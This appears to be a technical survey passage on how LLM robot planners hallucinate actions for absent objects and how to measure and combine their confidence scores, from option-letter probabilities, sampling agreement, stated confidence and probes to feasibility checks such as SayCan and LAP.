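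Even the low rates in the table should be read carefully, because a goal can mention no absent object and still be wrong. One model, told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and chose a pair of trousers instead. Both goals score zero for hallucination. When everything needed was missing, some goals mentioned no absent object. Of these, 74% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were refusals or empty plans, compared with 66% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 43% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Most of the remaining goals used objects that were in the room instead.

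### Why the probability can stay high

HEAL scored symbolic goals without using a robot, and it didn't record how confident the models were. But the way a planner assigns probabilities is good reason to expect that it will be highly confident in some hallucinated actions.

The instruction names the microwave, which makes the word "microwave" likely later in the text. The evidence against it is much weaker, since a list of objects doesn't normally mention what is absent. To lower the probability, the model has to compare the instruction with the list and detect that the microwave is missing. In the earlier example, "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" had a probability of 0.46, with 0.97 for its last word. Suppose that removing the microwave from the scene lowers the last word's probability to 0.90. The probability of the whole sentence then falls only to 0.43. A threshold strict enough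 to reject this action would also reject many actions that are possible.

Multiple-choice scoring has a different problem. Suppose the planner lists three actions for the kitchen without a microwave, and all three need one. The model's next-token probabilities for the letters A, B and C are 0.027, 0.002 and 0.001. The remaining 0.97 goes to other text, such as the start of a sentence pointing out that there is no microwave. The software keeps only the letters and rescales them to sum to 1:

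$$p(A) = \frac{0.027}{0.027 + 0.002 + 0.001} = 0.90$$

In a kitchen with a microwave, the three letters might have had probabilities of 0.81, 0.06 and 0.03, and rescaling would again give option A 0.90. The rescaled number only compares A with B and C, so it would be the same whether all three were sensible or all three impossible. The total before rescaling is 0.03 in the first kitchen and 0.90 in this one. It is worth keeping because a low total can warn that the scene does not support the options. But if the prompt requires a letter, the model may put nearly all its probability on letters in both kitchens, which would remove the warning.

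*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models on text tasks. Instead of writing an answer, these models return a probability for each choice on a list, and the probabilities must sum to 1. On lists with no correct choice, the average probability of the top choice was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and task. Asking a model to write out its scores doesn't avoid the problem if the prompt also requires them to sum to 1. A robot prompt in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) sets this requirement for the scores of the robot's possible behaviours and forbids giving all of them zero.

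Rescaling also makes a low score hard to interpret. If two bowls are equally good, each should ideally get 0.5, even though both actions are possible, so a low score is not a sign of hallucination. In practice, models don't split the probability evenly between equally good choices. When Munot listed five identical copies of a correct choice, each should have received 0.2, but the average gap between the highest and lowest copies was 17 to 79 percentage points. A single high score therefore can't rule out ambiguity.

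### What a "none of these" option repairs

A "none of these" option, like the one KnowNo adds to its lists, is meant for cases where every action is bad. The table continues the microwave example with invented numbers. For simplicity, adding this option does not change the original values for A, B and C. Before rescaling, the option's value is 0.27 for a model that readily uses it and 0.003 for one that rarely does.

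| Option | Without the extra option | Model that uses it readily | Reluctant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| C. Open the microwave door | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| D. None of these | – | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The robot stops when it uses the first model, but the extra option changes very little for the second model, which still assigns a confidence of 0.82 to an impossible action.

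Real models choose "none of the above" less often when the wrong options look plausible. When Munot filled the lists with unrelated choices, the three models chose it 93% to 100% of the time. They chose it only 7% to 37% of the time on questions about which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated in a case, where the wrong articles came from the original list. A planner's options probably resemble the harder lists, because the planner wrote them to fit the instruction. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the performance of 28 language models fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

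Even when a model uses the option well, its choice doesn't show the reason. For example, the kitchen may have no microwave, or the planner may have left the stove off its list. The option also doesn't help when a bowl is mislabelled.

The missing experiment would record a planner's confidence on hallucinated and grounded actions separately and compare the two. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) comes close. Three small current models, each with and without a short reasoning step, had to classify household instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The infeasible ones named a missing variant of something in view, such as another flavour. Derner asked each question ten times and used the votes as a measure of confidence. All ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and setting. Votes this uniform can express little doubt, but the figures pool all four kinds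 of instruction, so they don't show how confident the models were about the infeasible ones. Derner also had the models rate ambiguity, infeasibility and risk separately from 0 to 1, so the three scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

### Tests of newer planners

Vision-language planners can see the scene, which could help them notice a missing object. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RoboAbstention, a set of 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs from robot datasets. The planner should hold back on every instruction, for one of eight reasons. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each of six models held back, overall and for four of the reasons.

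| Model | All eight reasons | Absent object | State already as requested | Missing ability | Ambiguous object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 75.2 | 28.5 | 44.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 59.4 | 7.2 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 47.7 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
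| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of the planner that Google DeepMind now sells to robot developers, went ahead with two thirds of the instructions about objects that were not in the scene. The third column matters less than the others because turning off a monitor that is already off does no harm. Another model sorted GPT-5.4's mistakes and attributed 430 of them to an invented object, such as a red card beside a box that had none. In 90 cases, GPT-5.4 chose a lookalike, such as handing over a toy apple instead of a real one.

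More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini worse at detecting absent objects. With no reasoning, it abstained on 12.7% of the instructions that referred to such objects, compared with 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. This is consistent with the Gemini 2.5 Flash result in HEAL.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. The default prompt was an instruction to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task, and it didn't include the option to decline. When Yeke and colleagues added a rule listing the situations in which to hold back, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score on a subset of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. But the robot should not carry out any instruction in the set, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how many feasible tasks the new prompt would cause a model to refuse.

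TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by Sobczak and colleagues, does include possible tasks. It has 206 navigation instructions for one simulated apartment, 40 of which refer to things that aren't there, such as a piano. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 67.5% of those 40 when its prompt listed the map's objects. When it could look up objects and rooms with software tools, it rejected 92.5%, but its accuracy on possible tasks with several steps fell from 80% to 66%. A simple program with no language model rejected 82.5%. It matches words in the instruction to object types on the map and fails if it finds no match. The program did very poorly on nearly everything else, including ambiguous instructions. Still, the comparison suggests that a system can detect absent objects largely by looking them up.

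People are much better than the models tested so far at noticing when a scene does not support a request. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people and models questions about filmed rooms. Some questions had a false premise, such as what material the teddy bear on the bed was made of when there was no teddy bear. People declined to answer 94% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 40% and GPT-5 declined 13%. Such questions may be common in ordinary use. When the researchers had 50 people write 500 questions for a robot, 32.4% lacked some of the information needed for an answer, though that figure includes ambiguous questions.

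An object missing from one photograph may only be out of view. RoboAbstention counts it as a failure when a planner proposes to search for an object and then pick it up. But searching is often right for a robot that can move around, as it was when the HomeBody humanoid fetched the medicine. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, requires the robot to explore the named area before it reports that an object isn't there. Simply adding a "not found" action could make the robot give up too early.

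### Checking a plan before the robot acts

In the most dependable check, a program separate from the planner compares the plan with the scene. For each action, the program lists the objects, states and abilities the action needs, then looks for evidence of each. Here is the check for "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", in a kitchen where the microwave door is shut.

| The action needs | Evidence | Result |
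|---|---|---|
| A plastic bowl | The detector reports one | Supported, if the label is right |
| A microwave | Visible in the image | Supported |
| An open door | The image shows it shut | Contradicted |
| A skill for placing a bowl | In the skill library | Supported |

Whatever the sentence's probability, the planner now has to add a step that opens the door, and that step needs its own check. If the skill library has no routine for opening doors, the robot should stop and tell the person why.

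Whoever wrote the skill should supply the list of needs, since a planner that missed the door once may miss it again. The matching has to allow for synonyms, or the robot will reject actions that use a "washer" when the scene lists it under another name. It also needs a third result, "unknown", for anything out of view, and the robot should respond to that result by looking. A feasibility score can replace these fixed results with an estimate of the probability that the action is possible.

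Two errors can still get through. The shower passes every line of such a table, so something also has to check that the action serves the instruction. The mislabelled bowl passes too, and more checks help only if they don't all rely on the same label. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a single misidentified object can enter the task description, the skill's input and the record of the scene, which then agree because they share the error. For a bowl that might be metal, a second camera angle helps more than another program reading the first camera's list.

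Anyone who plans to rely on the check or on the planner's confidence should first test both on tasks that are impossible by design. A good method is to take tasks the robot can do and make an impossible version of each by changing one thing, for example by removing the microwave, disabling the skill that opens its door, or giving the planner a false label. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) pairs tasks this way, with a wrong attribute, an absent object or an absent room in the impossible version. The possible versions show how often the robot refuses tasks it could have done.

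It helps to record what the planner did as well as whether it failed. *OntoPlan* (2026) sorts responses to impossible tasks into requests for clarification, plans for the wrong object or goal, plans that can't run, and no plan at all. A plan that can't run will probably stop by itself, but a plan for the wrong object may run and leave something on, such as the shower.

Recording the confidence score for both twins would also provide the comparison missing from HEAL. If the score is 0.9 both with and without the microwave, no threshold can separate the two cases. The test needs a fair number of pairs. *OntoPlan* used only ten impossible tasks. A planner that handled all ten correctly could still fail on up to 26% of such tasks, at the 95% confidence level. Derner's system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, so the same upper limit for its failure rate is 2.1%.

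## Choosing a confidence score

Anyone who runs such a test must choose which score to record. KnowNo uses the probability of an option letter. A builder could instead sample ten plans from the same planner and count how many agree, prompt the planner for a numerical confidence, or prompt it to label its own plan correct or incorrect. A builder who has the model's weights can also train a small classifier to predict success from the model's internal activity. These scores can differ widely for the same plan.

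### How to compute each score

Multiple-choice scoring runs the model once to write the options and again to get the probability of each option's letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models, uses these probabilities before and after rescaling. Both versions come from the first token of the response, so if the model reasons before it answers, neither gives the probability of the letter it eventually chooses.

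Sampling agreement needs only the planner's text. The builder sends the same prompt ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and groups the plans by meaning. Suppose the request about the bowl and the microwave produces these ten plans.

| Plan | Times | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 4 | Plastic |
| microwave the plastic bowl | 2 | Plastic |
| heat the food in the plastic bowl | 1 | Plastic |
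| put the metal bowl in the microwave | 3 | Metal |

The plans have two meanings, split 7 to 3, so the agreement is 0.7. Semantic entropy puts the whole split into one number. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations in language models. If $p_c$ is the share of samples with meaning $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.61$$

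The entropy is 0 when all the plans mean the same thing and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. Without the grouping, the four wordings would give 1.28, and the planner would look much less certain than it is. Entropy can also differ between cases with the same agreement. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same agreement of 0.7, but its entropy is 0.94. The robot can ask "plastic or metal?" when the plans have only two meanings, but it may need a fuller explanation when they have four.

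Grouping is easier for robot actions than for ordinary prose, because a program can convert each plan into a skill and a set of object identifiers and compare those. Longer plans need a rule for ignoring harmless differences, such as fetching the spoon before or after the bowl. If there are two bowls, a plan that refers only to "the bowl" belongs to neither group, and the program shouldn't assign it to one.

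Verbalised confidence takes one more line in the prompt and a few more tokens of output. A program then has to extract the number from the reply, where it may appear as "75%", "0.75" or "75 out of 100". The most common problem is that the number is high and varies little. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had to exclude one model's numeric ratings on a set of exam questions because more than 98% of them were 100.

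For self-evaluation, a method that Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022, the builder puts the finished plan into a new prompt, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

Because the question concerns a single plan, the plan doesn't have to share probability with other plans. Two equally suitable bowls can both score high, and every action in a list of impossible ones can score low. A robot can also ask this kind of question after it has moved. *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (2024) gave a vision-language model an image taken after each subtask, asked whether the expected state held, and tested the probability and entropy of the answer as signs of failure.

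A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows how much work it takes to train and test a probe. The researchers cut records of an agent's runs after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and replayed the exact tokens through a model with 40 layers. They took the last token's 2,048 activations from each of four layers and trained a probe to predict the run's outcome. They kept all runs of one task on the same side of the split between training and test data, which stops a probe from scoring well by recognising the task. They also compared the probe with a predictor that used only the length of the record, because long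 runs may fail more often.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Token probabilities | One short run once the options exist | Near-certainty after reasoning; letter bias |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text only | Nine more full runs | All ten plans share one misreading of the scene |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | High whatever the plan |
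| Probability that its own plan is correct | Token probabilities, or repeated votes | One short run | Favours the model's own plans |
| Probe | Weights and labelled outcomes | Very little after training | Learns the task or the length of the run instead of the plan's quality |

### Seven plans against three, and a stated 95%

Suppose the planner that produced the ten plans also states a confidence of 95%. If the robot has to be at least 85% confident to act, it would go ahead if it used the stated figure, but ask first if it used the agreement of 0.7.

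We can check the 95% without knowing which bowl the person wants. Suppose the planner gives 95% confidence in all ten runs, but picks the plastic bowl in seven and the metal bowl in three. The person wants only one bowl, so at most seven of the ten plans are right, and the stated confidence is at least 25 points too high for this request.

Even if seven of ten sampled plans choose the plastic bowl, 0.7 may be the wrong confidence score. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for the planner's true rate of choosing plastic runs from 35% to 93%. The standard error of a share $p$ from $n$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.14 for ten samples here and 0.07 for forty. More samples would give a better estimate of how often the planner chooses plastic, but they wouldn't show whether that choice is correct, and in a household where the plastic bowl belongs to the dog, it is wrong.

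The two numbers may also refer to different events. All ten plans put something in the microwave, and the 95% may refer only to that step. A builder can check by asking for the probability that the person means the plastic bowl, rather than for the planner's confidence in its plan.

In this case the robot should ask, because the question takes a few seconds and three plans in ten would put metal in a microwave. If all ten plans are instead identical but the stated confidence is 60%, asking which bowl the person wants may not help. The plans all rely on the same image, so they may agree even if the bowl is blurred or shiny. The low confidence is a good reason to look at the bowl again.

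### Evidence from simulated worlds

*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) elicited confidence from agents playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a world of blocks. The study used no physical robot. The agents attempted ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tasks, ranging from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, with up to 6,000 steps per attempt. They ran on GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, or on MineLLM or STEVE, two models specialised for Minecraft.

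At each step the agent stated how confident it was in what it perceived and in its planned actions, and the researchers averaged these numbers over the steps of five attempts. They compared a plain question with four other prompts, which had the agent review its answer in a separate session, reason step by step, write a plan before solving the task, or give several answers with a probability for each.

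The table reports expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE is the average gap between confidence and the observed success rate, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method in the last row adds three techniques to the plain question: sampling alternative actions, describing the scene again from another angle, and considering hypothetical changes to it.

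| Prompt | GPT-4V ECE | GPT-4V AUROC | MineLLM ECE | MineLLM AUROC | STEVE ECE | STEVE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Separate review | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Plan, then solve | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Several answers | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
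| Plain question, three techniques added | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Every alternative improved on the plain question for every model, which is the firmest result. The difference between 0.83 and 0.82 is not meaningful with 30 tasks. MineLLM's confidence scores remained poor under every prompt, perhaps because specialised training damaged its general language ability, as Yu and colleagues suggest. Of the added techniques, sampling alternative actions helped most, and most of the benefit came within ten repetitions. Hypothetical questions sometimes made results worse, especially with STEVE.

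Yu and colleagues also scored perception and reasoning separately. Confidence in perception distinguished correct from incorrect responses better than confidence in reasoning did, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.71. These values don't match the plain-question row of the main table, so the comparison between them is more informative than the exact numbers. It is still a reason to ask a kitchen planner two questions, whether the bowl is plastic and whether it is the bowl the person wants. The study doesn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities or semantic entropy, so it can guide the wording of the question but not the choice among the five scores.

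*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) also addresses unclear requests, by estimating separately how clear the task description is and how familiar the task is. It estimates familiarity with random network distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on known tasks. Its copying errors grow on tasks unlike those. The request about the bowls would be familiar but unclear, and a single score can't represent both.

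Training can also improve a model's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld and TextWorld, two text-only simulated worlds, and rewarded it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without a drop in its success rate. In ALFWorld, though, the researchers found no improvement in telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A robot that heats soup in the same kitchen every day and drops the bowl one time in five would need to make that distinction.

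### What question answering and programming add

The most careful recent comparisons of these scores come from question answering and programming, and none of them involved a robot.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness grade fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question, compared with 0.70 for the stated confidence. It rose to 0.76 when the answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

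Changing where the tokens were read changed which score had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, by margins too large to attribute to chance. A researcher could therefore have made either score look better by choosing where to read the tokens. The token score's average also rose from 0.15 to 0.73, so a threshold chosen with one prompt doesn't carry over to another. A builder should read the probability in the same prompt that produces the plan, and reset the threshold after editing that prompt.

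Results on multiple-choice questions were much less sensitive to the prompt. When the models saw options and answered with a letter, changing the prompt shifted the difference in AUROC between the scores by only 0.04 on average, and never changed which score was better. This is one reason to use lettered options for robot planners, although Qwen3.5-9B's calibration still shifted a great deal.

Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers they supplied. Correct answers received only 0.06 more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. On one question set, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 0.11, about twice that difference. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer slightly more confidence than another model's. A planner asked to approve plans could similarly rate a plan higher when it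 uses a familiar phrase such as "washing machine" instead of "washer".

With images, the model's stated confidence may also depend little on what it has just written about the scene. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, wrote before stating its confidence. In 64–73% of cases, the model's confidence in its perception hardly changed. Training meant to improve calibration raised that share to 70–79%.

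According to Kumaran, a model's stated confidence follows its readiness to stand by its answer. He had models answer a question and report their confidence, without telling them that a decision would come later. He then asked them either to pass the answer to a user or to reply "I don't know". In four models that don't reason before answering, the calibrated probability of the option letter separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

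Stated confidence was much better at predicting the later decision than at predicting correctness. On a ten-step verbal scale, its AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the decision than for correctness, and for numbers from 0 to 100 the difference was 0.20. For the letter probability, the difference was only 0.02. Kumaran then removed from the verbal ratings everything that the letter probability could account for. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

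If a planner can already ask for help, its stated confidence may mostly repeat its decision about whether to ask. The letter probability is more likely to reveal an error that the planner would act on without asking for help. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the two scores carry partly independent information about when a model abstains, so recording both has some value.

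Letter probabilities don't keep their advantage in models that reason before answering. Kumaran found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the letter probability did in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models. This fits the earlier example, in which a single passage of reasoning leads to a probability of 0.99 for whichever bowl the reasoning supports. However, stated confidence in reasoning models still predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness.

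A robot mostly needs to know how likely it is to succeed before it starts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for this estimate on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this ranking, though successive Claude models did improve.

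In a second experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it could do half of them. The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Putting a robot's record of dropped bowls in the prompt might therefore make its planner more cautious in general without helping it predict which bowls it will drop.

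The third experiment used 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and the models gave a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were gaining information. Models that reasoned did no better than those that didn't. Barkan and colleagues had expected the opposite of both results.

### Reading the planner's internal states

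A model's activations can contain information about a plan that its answer leaves out. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) asked models whether candidate answers to planning problems were valid, and trained linear probes to make the same judgement from the models' activations. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models' own judgements 50%. In 32% of all cases, the probe was right and the model's output was wrong. These figures imply that the reverse happened in about 16% of cases, so the probe provides an additional check but is also often wrong. Results varied by problem type, and the highest probe accuracy for any type was 88%.

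Probes have done far better on narrow planners. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied models trained on sequences of valid actions in puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Probes on the middle and upper layers almost perfectly identified whether the next action was valid. They were much less consistent at recovering facts about the current state, such as which block lies on which. The validity of a move in Blocksworld depends on a few written rules, while an action in a kitchen can fail in many more ways.

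Kumaran also probed the internals of Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, just after it answered a factual question. The probe for correctness reached an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as the letter probability and the two stated scores combined, so on those questions probing the internals was no better than combining scores from the output. A probe trained to predict whether the model would later stand by its answer reached 0.94.

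These results concern models that produce text. *VLAConf* (2026) applies a related idea to the internal features of models that output motor commands directly.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Some confidence scores, however accurate, require data that the user may not be able to access. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read every token probability and activation. Through a developer's API, what the user can read depends on the model and its settings.

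OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so a builder who plans with either of them gets no token probabilities. Turning reasoning off may not be enough. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer's January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, reported that the probabilities came back empty whenever the output had to follow a fixed data format. Robot software often requires such a format, so a builder should check whether newer models have the same problem.

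Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both settings for token probabilities as ignored. Most unsupported settings produce no error, so a program can request the probabilities and keep running without receiving them.

Support for token probabilities varies among Google's Gemini models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. The exchange doesn't cover Gemini 4. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting for log-probabilities, but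 a given model may not support it, and a single test request will show whether it does.

### Working without token probabilities

A builder can still use lettered options by having the planner choose ten times and counting how often it picks each option. Shuffling the options before each run evens out the planner's bias toward certain letters. If the planner reasons before it answers, the count reflects ten separate passages of reasoning, while the probability of the final letter reflects only one.

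Ten runs take more computation than one, but not necessarily much more time, because developers can send the requests together. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one response per request, so ten samples need ten requests. If the shuffled options come last, every prompt begins with the same instruction, object list and images, and prompt caching can store the processed beginning for reuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer prompt caching, but Anthropic's compatibility interface doesn't support it. When reasoning is on, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting, so they can't raise it to make the samples more varied.

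For self-evaluation, the builder asks the planner several times whether the plan is correct and uses the share of "True" answers as the score. This takes less compute than sampling whole plans if the planner answers briefly, but the score is still biased towards the planner's own work.

Sampling is the better starting point for a reasoning planner whose token probabilities are unavailable. Kim and Kang cite 2024 work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Stated confidence is still worth recording because it takes so little extra computation. For a planner that answers without reasoning and does return token probabilities, reading the probabilities of the option letters takes less computation than drawing ten samples, and Kumaran's results support using them. None of this evidence comes from robots, so a builder should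 log every available score and compare them on the robot's own trials.

A closed model can also write the plan while an open model scores it. The probability then reflects the open model's confidence, and that model may lack the images or knowledge behind the plan. The score will probably be low even for good plans, because Kim and Kang found that models give lower token scores to answers they didn't generate in the same prompt. The builder would have to set the threshold using plans written by the closed model and scored the same way.

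## Adding evidence from perception and the robot's skills

Option letters, sampled plans, stated confidence and probes all come from the language model, and none of them measures whether the gripper can hold a particular bowl. Roboticists therefore combine the language model's score with a feasibility score, which estimates whether an action is possible, and sometimes whether it is safe, for this robot in this scene. The feasibility score can come from an object detector, the robot's practice at a skill, or another question to a language model.

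### SayCan's rule

SayCan is an early and influential example. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues tested it on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). SayCan's planner, Google's PaLM, scores each skill on a fixed list, such as "pick up the apple", rather than writing actions freely. The language score, p(a | i), is the probability that PaLM gives to the description of skill a as the next step for instruction i.

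The robot needs the chance that running the skill from its current state s makes progress on the instruction. The skill either succeeds or fails, so

$$P(\text{progress}) = P(\text{progress} \mid a \text{ succeeds}) \, P(a \text{ succeeds} \mid s) + P(\text{progress} \mid a \text{ fails}) \, P(a \text{ fails} \mid s)$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the last term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that it was the right skill to choose, and they use the language score for that probability. This leaves

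$$\text{score}(a) = p(a \mid i) \times P(a \text{ succeeds} \mid s)$$

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the best option is "done".

The chance of success comes from a value function, a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict how much reward a skill will earn from the current state. The reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected reward, 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), equals the probability of success. The value of "pick up the apple" is high when the camera shows an apple and low when it shows an empty space, however well the words fit the instruction.

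To measure what the value functions contribute, Ahn and colleagues had three people judge the robot's plans for 101 instructions, with and without them.

| Instructions | Number | Correct plans, language score × value | Correct plans, language score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, in everyday words | 15 | 100% | 73% |
| Object described indirectly | 15 | 67% | 53% |
| Action described indirectly | 15 | 100% | 87% |
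| Every step spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% |
| Varied starting states | 11 | 64% | 18% |
| Requests from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 67% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% |

The value functions led to 17 more correct plans. Five of these came from the 11 instructions with varied starting states, where the robot might already be holding the can it had to put on the counter, but the instruction didn't include that information. When the instruction included every step, the value functions made no difference.

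The language score alone is a fairly weak baseline. In a stronger baseline, PaLM wrote its plan freely and software matched each step to the most similar skill. This produced correct plans 74% of the time, ten points less than SayCan. When the robot carried out SayCan's plans, it completed 74% of the tasks in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and 60% in a real kitchen.

### Feasibility without training: LAP and LBAP

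A value function needs training for each kind of skill. Mullen and Manocha (2024) avoid this training in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*. They take KnowNo's lettered options and multiply the probability of each letter by a feasibility score, which they compute in several ways.

The simplest evidence to add is an object-list check. Software extracts the objects that an option mentions and looks for them in the list from the robot's perception system. The score is 1 if all are listed and 0 if any is missing. HEAL used the same kind of comparison to count hallucinated objects.

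A detector-based score preserves some of the detector's uncertainty. The detector searches the camera image for each object in the option and returns a probability for each, which are averaged to give the score. If it finds an object in the same place as something already on the list, the score drops to 0, because the two names probably refer to one thing. Averaging makes the score too high when an action needs every object. If the detector gives the microwave 0.95 and the plastic bowl 0.05, an option that needs both scores 0.50, although the robot can't carry it out without the bowl.

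Neither method can reject the metal bowl, because the bowl and the microwave are both present. To catch such cases, Mullen and Manocha show the language model the object list and the option, and ask whether the action is "possible and safe". They use the probability of "True" as the score. One of the worked examples in their prompt is a metal bowl going into a microwave, with the answer "False". A low score for the metal bowl is therefore not evidence that the model would recognise a danger missing from its examples.

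In real-world kitchen tests with GPT-4, the object-list check and the "possible and safe" question together reduced the help rate from KnowNo's 63% to 42%, at a success rate of 70%. The researchers report this drop of 21 percentage points, or a third of the questions, as "over 33%". In a simulated tabletop task, the object-list check alone reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9%, at a success rate of 60%.

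The kitchen tests measured planning and navigation, but not grasping. The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled machine without an arm, so a person picked up the object and put it in the robot's basket. A trial counted as a success if the robot named the correct actions, drove to within a metre of the target and faced it. The main tests also gave both methods a correct list of objects. Mullen and Manocha tried many thresholds and compared the methods at equal success rates, but a robot's owner has to choose a threshold before seeing the results.

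The researchers later renamed LAP to LBAP. The June 2025 version of *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) describes the combination as Bayesian inference that accounts for "both scene grounding and world knowledge", in place of LAP's feasibility metric. It reports the same reduction of over 33% at 70% success.

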